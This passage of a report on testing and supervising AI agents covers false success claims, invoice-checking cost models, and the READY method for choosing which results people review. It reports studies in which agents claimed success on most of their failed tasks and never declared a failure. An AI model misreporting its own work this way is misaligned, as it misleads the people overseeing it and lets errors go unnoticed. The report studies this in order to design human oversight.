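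Many tests will be inconclusive, and it is better to report that than to force a verdict. In the procedure *AgentAssay* (2026) describes, an agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the target and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is "inconclusive". In one example with 50 runs and a target of 85%, the interval starts at 78.9%, so the agent does not pass, but its true success rate may still meet the target.

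### Agents rarely report their own failures

Agents do not reliably say when they have failed, so a company still has to check their work. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 OSWorld tasks, and it failed to complete 71 of them. It claimed success at the end of 64 of those failed runs and never declared a failure. Of its 331 claims of success, 81% were true. Since it completed 80% of all the tasks, its claims gave almost no information about which ones it had completed.

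Other kinds of work give different results. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents claimed success in 76% of their failures on AppWorld's everyday API tasks. It tested old models such as GPT-4o, and the figure excludes runs in which the agent gave no final status. On τ²-bench, newer models claimed success in 45% of their failures in airline service, 47% in retail and only 3% in telecoms. The telecoms rate may be lower because the simulated customer can check whether the repair has worked.

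An AI judge is a poor substitute for this kind of check. Advani gave five models the records of τ²-bench conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Given a false claim of success and a true one, the best judge would rate the false claim as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to mark a task as completed when the agent ended with a confident message.

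### The cost of checking 1,000 invoices

Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a month, and each takes six minutes by hand, for a total of 100 hours. An agent gets 92% of them right, so it makes 80 errors a month. It reports three quarters of these, or 60, as done, in line with Advani's AppWorld figure, and flags the other 20 as problems.

If staff check every invoice for one minute and redo the 80 failures, the work takes 1,000 + 80 × 6, or 1,480 minutes. If they check nothing and redo only the 20 invoices the agent flags, it takes 120 minutes, but 60 errors go unnoticed. Skipping the checks saves 1,360 minutes, or about 23 minutes for each unnoticed error, so it is worthwhile only if such an error costs the company less than about 23 minutes of staff pay. A wrong cost centre might cost less than that to correct later, but a payment to the wrong supplier would almost certainly cost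 more.

A middle course is to check only the invoices most likely to be wrong. Suppose the company can pick out 300 that include the 20 the agent flagged and 45 of the 60 unreported errors. Checking these and redoing the failures takes 300 + 65 × 6, or 690 minutes, and leaves 15 errors unnoticed. The table adds the cost of the unnoticed errors to the staff time, in minutes a month:

| Cost of one unnoticed error | Check nothing | Check 300 | Check everything | Cheapest choice |
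|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 720 | 840 | 1,480 | Check nothing |
| 23 minutes | 1,500 | 1,035 | 1,480 | Check 300 |
| 60 minutes | 3,720 | 1,590 | 1,480 | Check everything |
| 120 minutes | 7,320 | 2,490 | 1,480 | Check everything |

If an unnoticed error adds more than 98 minutes of work, using the agent without checking its output takes longer than doing all the invoices by hand. If someone checks every invoice, the agent saves three quarters of the work.

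These results assume that staff find every error when they check, redo each failed invoice in six minutes and make no errors of their own. They also assume that all errors take up the same amount of time and that using the agent costs nothing. If staff miss a tenth of the unreported errors, six a month still get through. At 1,000 minutes each, these would take up 6,000 minutes, as much as processing every invoice by hand.

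The share of errors that the agent reports matters too. If r is the time to redo a job, c the time to check one, and q the share of all jobs with an unreported error, checking everything is cheaper than checking nothing when an unnoticed error costs more than:

break-even cost = r + c / q

In the example, q is 6%, so the break-even point is 6 + 1/0.06, or about 23 minutes. If the agent reported 90% of its errors as done, roughly as in Kumar and colleagues' test, the break-even point would fall to about 20 minutes. With the 45% share from airline service it would be 34 minutes, and with the 3% share from telecoms about seven hours. A reader can't tell from a public success rate, even a correct one, which of these applies.

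The time lost to an error usually differs between invoices as well. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 invoices are large, and each error loses 500 minutes on a large invoice and 10 minutes on any other. If errors are equally common in both groups, the total time is still 1,480 minutes if the company checks everything, 3,660 if it checks nothing, and 796 if it checks only the large invoices. The company can identify the large invoices without any information from the agent, since the amount is on the invoice.

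### READY: the cheapest checking that meets a target

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method for deciding which results people should check. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, start from a reliability target for the agent and its human checkers together, then look for the cheapest oversight policy (a rule for when a person steps in) that meets it.

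They tried the method on 750 clinical audits. In one, the agent searches a patient's record to decide whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. The policy is to accept the verdict if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise send the case to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

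reliability = (share accepted × success rate on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

The method has three steps:

1. Run the agent on all the cases, and use half of them to choose the threshold that requires the least review. Chatrath and colleagues aimed five points above the target here, because a threshold chosen to fit one set of cases tends to do worse on others.
2. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the other half.
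3. Approve the policy only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence bound on its reliability is at or above the target.

The table shows five of the 16 agents at a target of 76%. The first column of results comes from the half used to choose the threshold, and the others come from the unseen half.

| Model | Correct without review | Cases sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower limit | Meets the 76% target |
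|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only by sending every case to review |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were nearly tied on accuracy, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review. Sonnet's confidence better separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2 needed the least review and its estimate was just above the target, but the evidence was too weak to justify approving it. Gemini used only five confidence values, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the target with its margin.

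A leaderboard would not have helped predict these differences, because accuracy across the 16 agents had almost no correlation (−0.12) with how well an agent's confidence separated correct results from incorrect ones. This ability may not carry over between types of work either. Rabanser and colleagues found that it had generally improved in recent models on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA's general questions. A company that wants to rely on an agent's confidence should therefore test that confidence on the specific workflow.

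The 76% target is low enough to leave many errors. On the figures above, Sonnet's policy accepts roughly 115 wrong verdicts without review in every 1,000 audits, which is about 16% of the verdicts it accepts. For GPT-5.4, the figure is 133, or about 22%. A hospital would presumably want a much higher target, but it could not have set one above 90% in this study, because Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians get 90% of the reviewed cases right, and no policy did better than the clinicians.

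The 90% reviewer accuracy was not measured, and the result depends on it more for some agents than for others. GPT-5.4's policy would still meet the target if reviewers got 80.5% of their cases right, and Sonnet's if they got 67.7% right. The reviewed cases are probably harder than average, so a company that uses the method should measure its own reviewers' accuracy on those cases.

Comparing how much review agents need at a single target can also be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax. Qwen's rate was higher because the nearest threshold available to it far exceeded the target. A buyer should compare agents at several targets before concluding that one needs less review.

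### When to check less

The invoice formula also shows when a company can stop checking. Checking a job takes c minutes, and with probability q it replaces an unnoticed error of cost L with r minutes of rework. It is therefore worth doing as long as:

q > c / (L − r)

If an unreported invoice error loses the company 60 minutes, the limit on the unreported error rate is 1/54, or about 1.9%. The example agent's rate of 6% is more than three times that. After improving the agent, the company would need to check 161 randomly chosen invoices and find no unreported errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below the limit. If an error loses 1,000 minutes, the limit is 0.1% and the company would need to check nearly 3,000 invoices, or three months' work. For errors that lose this much time, it may be easier to stop the agent from making payments at all.

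A record without corrections is good evidence only if reviewers are really checking. People who supervise a mostly reliable system tend to become less attentive. Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals. They also suggest planting harmless errors, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve almost everything within seconds, the agent is already working without supervision, whatever the official procedure. If they catch 80% of the planted errors, the true rate of unreported errors is probably about a quarter higher than the recorded rate.

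The company can reduce checking gradually, starting with the cases where errors are rare and do little harm. It should still check a random sample of those cases, because otherwise it can't tell if the agent gets worse. Two of the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues do this with an AI judge that scores its confidence in each of the agent's answers. Experts review the low-scoring answers, and the teams also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

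An agent should be more reliable when people review less of its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but unacceptable if nobody reviews its work. They also found that two years of new models had brought only small gains in reliability, by which they mean consistency between runs, tolerance of changed conditions and well-judged confidence. A newer model's higher score is therefore not enough reason to check its work less.

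After any significant change to the agent, the company should bring back the checks until it has repeated its test. Hsu and colleagues include new models, scaffolds, tools and access rights among such changes. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends running the old and new versions on the same cases and counting only the cases where their results differ. Suppose the new version succeeds on 12 cases that the old one failed, and fails on four that the old one got right. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time, so the improvement may be luck. The company should still examine the four new failures and keep those cases in the test. It can retire a case when the work changes, but not because the new agent fails it.
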